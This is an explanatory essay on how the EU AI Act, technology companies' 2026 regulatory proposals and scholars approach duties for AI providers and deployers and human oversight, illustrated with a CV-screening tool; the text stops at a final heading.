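# Regulating AI systems and keeping people in charge of them: the proposals of technology companies, the EU and scholars

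## The three groups of proposers and the terms they use

AI regulation includes the laws, technical standards, codes and company commitments that limit how organisations build and use AI systems. Nearly all the proposals for such rules raise the questions of what duties the law should place on those who build or use AI, and how people can remain able to correct or stop an AI system once it is running. It is easy to answer one question and neglect the other. For example, a duty to publish test results does not settle who will switch the system off, and a well-designed stop button does not help if the company running the system has put nobody in charge of it.

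Three groups have made detailed proposals. The European Union has a general law on AI, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, usually called the AI Act. Technology companies have published principles for their own conduct and, more recently, drafts of the laws they would like governments to pass. Scholars have criticised both, and some have studied whether a person can supervise a machine at all. The European Commission says on its page *AI Act* that rules are needed partly because often nobody can find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell, for example, whether the system treated a job applicant unfairly.

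### One hiring tool, four terms

Suppose a software firm sells a program that reads CVs, scores each applicant and proposes whom to reject. A supermarket chain buys it to fill warehouse jobs, and one of the chain's recruiters uses it every day. The Commission lists CV-sorting software among the AI Act's high-risk uses, which carry the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban.

The software firm is the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks), or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A provider need not charge money. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Private use does not count, so a jobseeker who polishes her CV with a chatbot at home is not a deployer. A company in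 any line of business can be a provider, so if the chain paid a contractor to build a sorting tool and ran it under the chain's own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

"Deployer" replaced "user" during the drafting of the Act. Yesiltuna (2026) compared the drafts and concluded that the final text brought a new actor into EU law. The change is useful because in ordinary speech the user is the recruiter at the screen, but the duties fall on the chain. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the provider and the deployer both have duties on human oversight, since Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design for it and Article 26 covers what the deployer does with the system.

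The chain can run the tool in two ways. In the cautious version, no rejection letter leaves until the recruiter confirms it. She is then a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before each output takes effect. In the faster version, the tool sends the letters itself, and the recruiter watches a dashboard where she can hold a letter back. She is then a human on the loop, meaning that the system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

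Kevin Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux 2026) proposes telling the two apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing. A recruiter who approves two hundred rejection letters an hour without reading them is still in the loop, because no letter goes out until she clicks. If each letter instead goes out automatically unless she vetoes it within ten minutes, she is on the loop, though her screen may look much the same. A well-known scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) puts these two arrangements at neighbouring levels, five and six. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats a change of kind as just another step.

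How much power a person on the loop has depends on whether she can act before a decision takes effect. If the recruiter reads the log every Friday, after the letters have gone, she can change next week's settings but cannot recall this week's rejections. If the letters wait until Friday, she can still stop each one, so Baum and Laux class this with live supervision despite the delay. In a third case, which they call anticipatory, the people in the chain decide beforehand what the tool may do, for instance that it may never reject anyone for a gap in employment, and revise the rule when the results look wrong.

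Not everyone uses the words this way. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses "in the loop" to mean human intervention in every decision cycle, which the Commission thought often neither possible nor desirable. Its "on the loop" includes intervention while the system is still being designed. The Commission also had a wider term, "human in command", for the power to decide when and whether to use a system, which the supermarket's board has. More recent popular usage is closer to the switch. For example, datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, illustrates "on the loop" with a bank whose system blocks suspicious payments by itself, with an analyst who can reverse the block.

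None of these positions guarantees human oversight, which is people's ability to understand, monitor, override and stop a system while it is in use. Baum and Laux illustrate this with two EU laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". An employer might hope to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who clicks "approve". Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, and that click would not meet the requirement. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect applicants better than a perfunctory one in the loop.

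Baum and Laux go further and define an overseer as somebody outside the decision chain. Under this definition, a recruiter's required approval of every rejection does not count as oversight. This seems too strict for ordinary purposes, since a recruiter who reads every file and regularly refuses the tool's proposals is surely supervising it. Baum and Laux allow one person to be both decision-maker and overseer, and where no second person is available, they suggest that somebody higher up review the overall pattern of decisions. Their narrower claim, that a human signature on every decision does not prove anyone supervised the machine, is worth keeping.

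### How the main texts came about

The EU began with non-binding guidelines. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a European Commission page, describes the guidelines that a Commission-appointed expert group presented on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a first draft. They contain seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight. When the Commission welcomed the guidelines, it stated that they were not binding. It added a rule of thumb that still makes sense, that the less a person can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal. In July 2020 the experts issued a final checklist for developers and deployers to assess themselves.

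By then the Commission was preparing legislation. Its White Paper of 19 February 2020 called for high-risk systems in fields such as healthcare, policing and transport to be transparent, traceable and under human oversight. According to TechTarget's *EU AI regulation guidelines worry vendors*, the Commission also wanted authorities to be able to test and certify the data behind algorithms, much as they check cosmetics, cars or toys. EU product law has long required manufacturers to check certain goods against set requirements and mark them before sale, and the Commission's formal proposal of April 2021 applied that method to AI. Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, the member states' governments followed in May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages.

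Two years later the EU amended it. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the amending law followed on 8 July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so that those for hiring tools now start in December 2027, and loosened some other duties. It also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, so "deregulation" describes only part of the law.

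Companies started with principles too. IBM published its principles for trust and transparency in May 2018, and Google published its AI principles that June. TechTarget reported that IBM and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had called for more regulation in the weeks before the White Paper, apparently to get ahead of governments. Smaller vendors had doubts. Ted Kwartler of DataRobot, a machine-learning company, warned that data, talent and capital would eventually leave an over-regulated EU. Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) was more concrete than the early principles, proposing "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure and licences for the most capable models.

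The company texts of 2026 are far more detailed. In June Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which proposes legal obligations for developers, and OpenAI released a plan for a federal framework, introduced in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, called in July for a US-led body to screen the most advanced models. The proposals differ on how much power to give the state. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan, notes that the evaluator in that plan cannot block a release, whereas Anthropic's proposals would let the government do so.

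All three company proposals address mainly the United States and concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The supermarket's hiring tool would fall outside them. The obligations Anthropic proposes cover biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research, but not unfair rejection letters. The AI Act and the company proposals therefore address different dangers and overlap only partly, where the Act deals with general-purpose models.

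Scholars divide roughly into lawyers and researchers who study supervision. The lawyers study what the rules mean and whether they fit together. Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, for example, wrote in 2025 about the legal consequences of the AI Act's attempt to counter automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Research on supervision is much older than the AI Act. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a task often leaves the remaining human with a harder job and less practice at it. Among recent work on AI, *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) sorts the research by what overseers do, when they do it and who they are, and distinguishes the overseer from the person who operates the system. In the hiring case, those could be a supervisor at head office and the recruiter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), by Gaube, Langer, Miller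 and colleagues, presents a framework for effective oversight that grew out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Baum and Laux both took part in that work, so the two groups of scholars overlap.

### Law, standard, code and promise

The word "rules" covers measures that differ greatly in how binding they are. A binding law applies to companies whether or not they agree to it, and a public authority can enforce it. The AI Act is a binding law, and because it is an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state.

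A technical standard is a specification, usually from a standards body, of how to do something, such as how to test a system for errors or what to record in a log. Standards are not binding by themselves, but EU law gives some of them an extra effect. Once the Commission has cited a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard is called harmonised, and authorities presume that whoever follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. A provider may ignore the standard but must then show compliance in another way. Most providers would rather follow a standard, which is why late standards were one of the EU's stated reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

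The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office supervises. Providers must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign the code. Those who sign can point to it as evidence that they comply, but the 2026 amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that they give no presumption of conformity.

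The remaining kind of proposal is the company promise, which a company can withdraw whenever it wants. Google's 2018 principles listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons, but Google removed the list in February 2025. Companies continue to make new promises. On 4 December 2026, executives from several AI companies attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, which were not designed to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The same day, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted a White House statement on six American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the six undertook to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

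Companies' voluntary promises can become law, though. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. Legislators tend to require about as much as companies already do voluntarily. Companies therefore have a reason to write principles early, and everyone else has a reason to read them closely.

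### Four questions about enforcement

Knowing that a rule is binding does not settle whether anyone could enforce it. Four further questions do most of that work.

Some duties are more specific than others. The supermarket could claim to meet a duty such as "Recruiters must remain in control" whatever it did. It could clearly break a more specific one, such as "No rejection goes out until an employee has opened the applicant's file". Laws can be vague too. The AI Act requires effective oversight, and Baum and Laux admit that the threshold is hard to set when nobody has a true measure of "safe enough". The 2026 amendment made another duty vaguer. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

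*Can an outsider see evidence of compliance?* The file rule is worth little if only the chain can see the log. Published reports help if the company does not choose everything in them, and so does giving an independent examiner access. Anthropic proposes both for frontier developers. The 2019 checklist was a self-assessment and did not provide for an outside reader.

The party that may act on a breach might be a regulator, a court, a customer with a contract or a rejected applicant. For most systems under the AI Act it is a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also polices unsafe products, and for some it is the AI Office. An authority needs staff who can understand the evidence as well as the power to act, and the amendment cites the slow creation of national authorities as another reason for delay.

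*What is the sanction?* Fines are the obvious sanction, but an order to withdraw a system from the market may hurt a provider more. Anthropic proposes civil penalties that increase with a developer's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Its proposal covers all four questions but binds no one unless a legislature adopts it. The White House pledge is more specific than most promises, because it sets a date and has the companies hire an outside auditor by the end of December. Sputnik's account mentions no penalty for a company that misses the date.

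## Deciding which AI systems need oversight

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, so a provider must classify its system to know whether the requirement applies. The EU has specified how to classify systems in far more detail than the companies or the scholars have, and it leaves most of the classification to providers.

A provider must also check whether its software counts as an AI system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current definition, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that doesn't infer how to generate its outputs falls outside the Act, even if it makes decisions. The Act also excludes systems intended solely for military, national security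 or scientific research purposes.

### From banned practices to spam filters

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some practices. Providers may not build facial recognition databases by scraping the internet indiscriminately, and employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and they normally need authorisation beforehand. A 2026 amendment also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A provider that never meant its image generator for either purpose can still break the law if the system readily produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for providers to comply.

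Under Article 6(1) and Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and EU law already requires an outside body to check that product before sale. Some medical devices and toys need such a check. For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act leaves most of the AI requirements to each sector's own laws. The 2026 amendment made clear that AI which only makes a product more convenient or efficient is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger somebody.

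An AI system can also be classed as high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the listed uses within these areas count. For example, the list includes pricing life and health insurance but not car or home insurance.

A system's class depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool marketed as good for almost anything is high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. Ruling them out in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the tool sorting job applicants. Customers can change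 the class too. If the supermarket set a general office chatbot to rank CVs, it would change the chatbot's intended purpose and could take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

Article 50 deals with AI that might deceive people. Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones, although people often picture the Act's classes as layers of a pyramid. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure the applicants know it is a chatbot.

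Most AI is in none of these groups and counts as minimal risk, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Spam filters are the usual example. The organisations behind such systems have few duties under the Act beyond supporting their staff's understanding of AI.

### The exemption that providers grant themselves

Annex III would catch many trivial programs, so Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

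- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by making a written decision clearer without changing the conclusion.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A program that flags inconsistencies in a teacher's marking would qualify.
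- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

No system that profiles people qualifies for the exemption. Profiling here means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their performance at work.

The provider decides whether its system meets a condition for exemption, and no authority has to approve the decision. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, show this to national authorities on request, and register itself and the system in an EU database. The European Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendment would have dropped the registration duty, but the final law kept it. Without the register, authorities would have no list of the exempted systems and would hardly know which providers to ask for their reasoning. The Commission also encourages buyers to look systems up in the register, but entries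 for policing and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

An authority that suspects a provider has misclassified a system can examine the system and require the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them. There is no evidence yet of how honestly providers will use the exemption, because the high-risk rules for Annex III uses do not apply until 2 December 2027. Mondaq explains that systems already in service by then will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, although the position of systems used by public authorities is less clear. A software firm could therefore sell its hiring tool in November 2027 and not have to meet the high-risk requirements for years.

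### Why a person in the loop does not change the class

In draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission states that a provider cannot take its system out of the high-risk class by putting a person in the loop. Adding a person does not change the system's intended purpose. If a provider could leave the class by promising some oversight, it would also escape Article 14's requirement for effective oversight.

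Human involvement can indirectly affect how the EU's AI Act treats a system. It may help a provider show that its system has only a minor task, for example because a person finishes the main work before the system is used. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must also take into account whether a person can override the system. A publisher need not label AI-written text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

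The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue them, but it extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission has promised one by the end of the year. The draft still matters in practice, because authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading, and a provider that departs from it will need to have its reasons in writing.

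### Worked example: a CV-ranking tool

Suppose the software firm changes its hiring tool so that it only ranks applicants, and a manager at the supermarket must approve the ranking before anyone receives a letter. Annex III covers recruitment and specifically mentions filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The firm then tries to claim the exemption.

Ranking applicants is not a narrow procedural task, because the European Commission does not count software that scores or ranks material for a person to assess as performing one. The tool does not improve finished work or check past decisions, because nobody has assessed the applicants yet. It is not preparatory either, since it gives the manager a specific evaluation of each applicant. Even if one of these exemptions applied, the tool would still be high-risk, regardless of the manager's signature, because it uses personal data to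 predict how well people would do a job, which is profiling.

The Commission gives a very similar example of a tool that produces a list such as "top 5 candidates" for recruiters, who may override it. It classes the tool as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. It also classes background-check software as high-risk when human review is formally part of the process but the risk scores largely determine who advances.

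The firm could sell other hiring software under the exemption, such as a program that books interviews or one that checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register. A program that writes job descriptions is also exempt if a recruiter has chosen the required qualifications, but not if the program chooses them. Splitting the ranking tool into modules would not exempt it, because the Commission treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

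Some of the boundaries between exempt and high-risk systems look harder to defend. The Commission exempts a program that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search, but classes as high-risk a tool that shortlists profiles matching a recruiter's criteria. A search that lists the best matches first does a little of both, since a recruiter with hundreds of CVs may never look past the top results. The rules also produce an odd result for software that audits past hiring decisions for bias. It can be exempt if it works on anonymised records, but if it evaluates the personal characteristics of individual recruiters, it is profiling them and would itself need human oversight.

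### Compute thresholds for general-purpose models

Intended purpose is a poor guide to the risks of a model that can be used for many tasks. The AI Act therefore has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Providers of these models must test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

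Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days.

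The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold as technology advances. These rules don't affect how a provider classifies a product built with the model. If the supermarket's hiring tool runs on a large language model, the tool's provider still classifies it by its use, and the model's developer has its own duties.

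In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic proposes the same compute figure but adds a test of the developer's size. The framework would cover developers whose models require more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The two tests give different answers for a medium-sized developer. Take a firm with a model trained on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $200 million of AI revenue and $400 million of research spending:

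| Measure | Threshold | The firm | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (EU and Anthropic) | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Yearly AI revenue (Anthropic only) | more than $500 million | $200 million | No |
| Yearly AI research spending (Anthropic only) | more than $1 billion | $400 million | No |

If the firm sells its model in the EU, it must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties unless it successfully argues for an exception. Under Anthropic's proposal it would have no duties. The size test spares smaller firms the cost of publishing a risk report every six months and hiring outside evaluators. But one of the dangers Anthropic wants to guard against is models helping people with biological weapons, and how much a model can help does not depend on how much its developer earns. A firm that spends $400 million a year on research could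 surely afford some testing.

Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, which could correct such a gap. Until the criteria changed, they would also exclude a very large company that trained a dangerous model with only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That model would fall below the EU's threshold too, but the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk.

### Uses, lists and compute: the objections

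IBM has long argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach it called "precision regulation" in a January 2020 policy paper. In May 2023 Christina Montgomery, then its chief privacy and trust officer, argued to a US Senate subcommittee that a chatbot that recommends restaurants affects society differently from a system that supports decisions on credit or employment, so the rules should differ. The same model might do both jobs, and the company that applies it knows the context best.

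Annex III is close to what IBM wanted. The chapter on general-purpose models, which Parliament and the member states' governments added during the negotiations, departs from IBM's approach. A good argument for the addition is that some dangers do not come from any declared use. Nobody markets a model for designing pathogens, so a law based on intended purposes will not cover that use. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may also be unable to examine or change that model. IBM supplies models to other businesses, and its approach would move duties from suppliers to their customers.

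Scholars have also objected to the fixed list. In *Taking AI risks seriously* (2023), Claudio Novelli, Federico Casolari, Antonino Rotolo and colleagues argued that the Act's classes depend on broad fields of application and can therefore misjudge the size of a risk. They proposed assessing specific scenarios instead. The Article 6(3) exemption partly does this, but it can only take systems out of the high-risk class. A dangerous use missing from Annex III stays outside that class until it is added. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without new legislation, but only within the existing eight areas.

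A list can also attach duties to the wrong organisation. In July 2026, sixteen arbitration bodies warned that the draft guidelines might do this and obscure who is accountable for a decision made with AI's help, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration*. The advantage of a list is that a provider can read it before it starts building. Scenario-by-scenario assessment would rely more heavily on providers' judgement of their own products, which is already the weak point of Article 6(3).

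The compute threshold has drawn sharper criticism. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast, and that existing thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. They can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it responds, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count.

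Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs, but recommended it as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. The EU's rule works roughly this way, since a provider can contest its model's classification, although a provider whose challenge fails takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties.

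Anthropic shares part of Hooker's worry. It thinks that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities, like those in companies' own safety frameworks, may then make sense. Such a threshold would match the danger more closely, but a developer learns what a model can do only after someone has tested it, while it knows its compute budget before training starts.

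## Designing a system so that a person can supervise it

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them, with suitable screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. This oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether a customer uses the system as intended or misuses it in a way the provider could have foreseen. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. In the hiring example, the recruiter is there to catch these remaining risks, so the software firm cannot use her as an excuse for selling an inaccurate tool.

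Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do and lets the provider and the deployer decide how to arrange the oversight. It requires a person to approve each output only for remote biometric identification. The Commission had considered more specific arrangements. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) lists the examples in the Commission's 2020 White Paper: a person approves an output before it takes effect, a person can revise it afterwards, somebody watches the system live and can switch it off, or the designers build in limits at which the system hands over to a person.

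The 2026 amendment did not change this wording. Its official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), goes straight from changes to Article 11 to changes to Article 17. The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where Articles 9 to 15 can apply less fully to AI in certain regulated products because the law on those products already protects people at least as well. These products do not include hiring tools.

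### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the customer

Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Article 14(3) lets the provider build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software firm can build in a delay before rejection letters go out, but it has to state in its instructions how many trained people the supermarket chain will need and what they should check, because it cannot hire recruiters for the chain.

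Article 14(3) does not require the provider to prefer a built-in measure. A firm could leave out the delay, which takes programming time, and instead write in the manual that customers should check rejections carefully. An authority could reply that nobody can effectively oversee such a tool, but it would have to argue this case by case.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's rule on automation bias concentrates on providers and neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, a recruiter with a quota of 200 files a day will rely on the system's scores whatever the provider has told her about bias. Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to draw on research on automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

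Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published one of the more practical readings of the article. Its non-binding guide grew out of a Spanish scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. Under AESIA (2025), the deployer chooses how much autonomy the system has, and the provider must build the mechanisms for each level it offers. The provider should also give guidance on how to organise supervision, which the deployer then adapts to its own staff. On this reading, the software firm should offer the chain a setting in which no letter is sent without approval, even if most customers will never turn it on.

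### Five abilities and a draft standard

Article 14(4) lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are turning them into engineering requirements in a draft European standard, prEN 18229-3. When AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, part 1 of the planned standard still covered human oversight together with logging and transparency. Human oversight now has its own part. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft by the British standards body BSI, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector.

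The German standards body, DIN, sells the draft from €105.20 and gives away only the table of contents. The headings in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) therefore tell the public which topics the requirements cover, but not how strict they are. They line up fairly well with the five abilities:

| Ability under Article 14(4) | Related headings in the draft | What the hiring tool might offer |
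|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it | Continuous monitoring measures; training material for designated persons | A list of CV formats that the tool reads badly, and a daily count of rejections |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias | Training files with deliberately wrong scores |
| Interpret the output correctly | Output interpretation support for designated persons | An explanation of what a score of 62 means and which parts of the CV affected it |
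| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Disregard; override; reverse | Controls for changing a result or reinstating an applicant |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Safe state transition | A button that holds all letters and keeps all applications |

AESIA wants a system to give different explanations to the staff who make decisions, the technicians who maintain it and the people it affects. It also recommends telling people what would have changed the result. For example, a recruiter who learns that an applicant would have passed with a forklift licence could quickly see that the tool had missed the licence on page two of the application. However, *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites a series of studies in which explanations and transparency did not guarantee that people understood a system or intervened reliably.

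Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of the five abilities as a legal requirement. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and a line of text on the login screen might arguably do that. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should have regulated the risk itself instead of asking for awareness. AESIA goes further than the article's wording and recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs and the deployer analyses how people respond. In its example, a system proposes welfare payments, and the official has to notice that the proposed amount does not fit the family's income, mark it as wrong and enter the right one.

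AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. That caution makes sense for an insulin pump but seems excessive for a CV tool, because the firm could add invented applicants to the daily queue and remove them before any letter goes out. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into real baggage scans. People are likely to be more careful when they know they are being tested, so live checks would give a more accurate result.

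The Act does not define "disregard", "override" or "reverse", but the draft treats them as separate functions, and the hiring tool would need a separate design for each. A recruiter disregards a score when she ignores it and reads the CV herself. She overrides it when she moves an applicant from "reject" to "interview" before the rejection letter goes out. Reversing is harder because the applicant has already received the letter. The tool must have kept the application, and somebody must write to the applicant again while the job is still open.

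Stopping a system safely can also take more than a stop button. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes a worked case on air traffic control, where nobody can pause an aircraft in flight while staff fix a software fault. A safe state there means that controllers take over with enough information to continue. An insulin pump that stopped could also harm its wearer. AESIA therefore wants every high-risk system to have both a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan that restores the process the system was supporting.

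### How much time the overseer has

The draft standard has headings on identifying risk scenarios and on the "reaction timeframe" before it lists its oversight measures. A risk scenario for the hiring tool might be that it misreads two-column CVs and rejects good applicants. If the warehouse fills its vacancies within three days, a recruiter has about three days to find and reinstate those applicants, even if the rejection letters went out in the first minute. A designer who works out this period can decide whether the overseer needs a live alert or only a report the next morning.

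Some systems act too fast for any person to intervene. The draft has a heading for this, the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", and Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car. The car may ask its driver to confirm a lane change, and it may choose its own route unless the driver objects, but when it brakes in an emergency, the driver cannot react in time to correct it. People can still set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand and adjust it after reviewing what happened. One product can therefore need several forms of supervision, and a provider that assigns one form to the whole car will choose the wrong one for some of its functions.

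The draft standard sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review takes the least work, because one person can read a week's decisions in a batch, but it may come too late for the people already affected. The draft evidently accepts it in some cases. AESIA advises against relying on it for high-risk uses, because the harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse, and usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many.

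This disagreement comes partly from different definitions of a human on the loop. AESIA means someone who steps in after the event, while Baum and Laux also include someone who supervises live, which answers much of AESIA's objection. Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring this corrective role, whether or not the person also approves each decision.

Alerts save the overseer's attention, but they work only if something detects the problem. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists several flawed assumptions about oversight, including that automated systems will hand control to people in atypical situations. If the hiring tool misreads a CV but assigns high confidence to the result, it will not raise an alert, and the recruiter will have no reason to open that file. A tool that raises too many alerts creates a different problem, which the draft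 seems to address under the heading "overload and conflict".

Continuous monitoring avoids dependence on alerts but requires somebody to pay attention for hours. It is also impossible when the system makes decisions faster than a person can check them. If the tool sends 400 rejection letters evenly over an eight-hour day, one goes out every 72 seconds. A recruiter who needs three minutes to read a CV falls further behind with each letter. A longer delay before sending would not help her, because the queue would grow at the same rate.

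### Two people for every face match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The value of a second checker depends on whether the two people check "separately". Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm one false match in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and copies it half the time, the figure rises to 5.5 in a hundred. The real figure may be higher still, since the same resemblance can fool two careful people.

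The draft standard covers this under headings on the independence of reviewers and on using technical means to prevent unreviewed identification outputs. The second suggests that the software itself should withhold a match until the review is complete. Other headings cover the reviewers' competence and the documentation of the process.

EU or national law can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate. In those fields a wrong match may lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception applies where an innocent person has most to lose. The obvious argument for it is speed, for example when police are looking for a missing child. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so officers must be able to disregard a match.

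### What the draft standard can settle, and when

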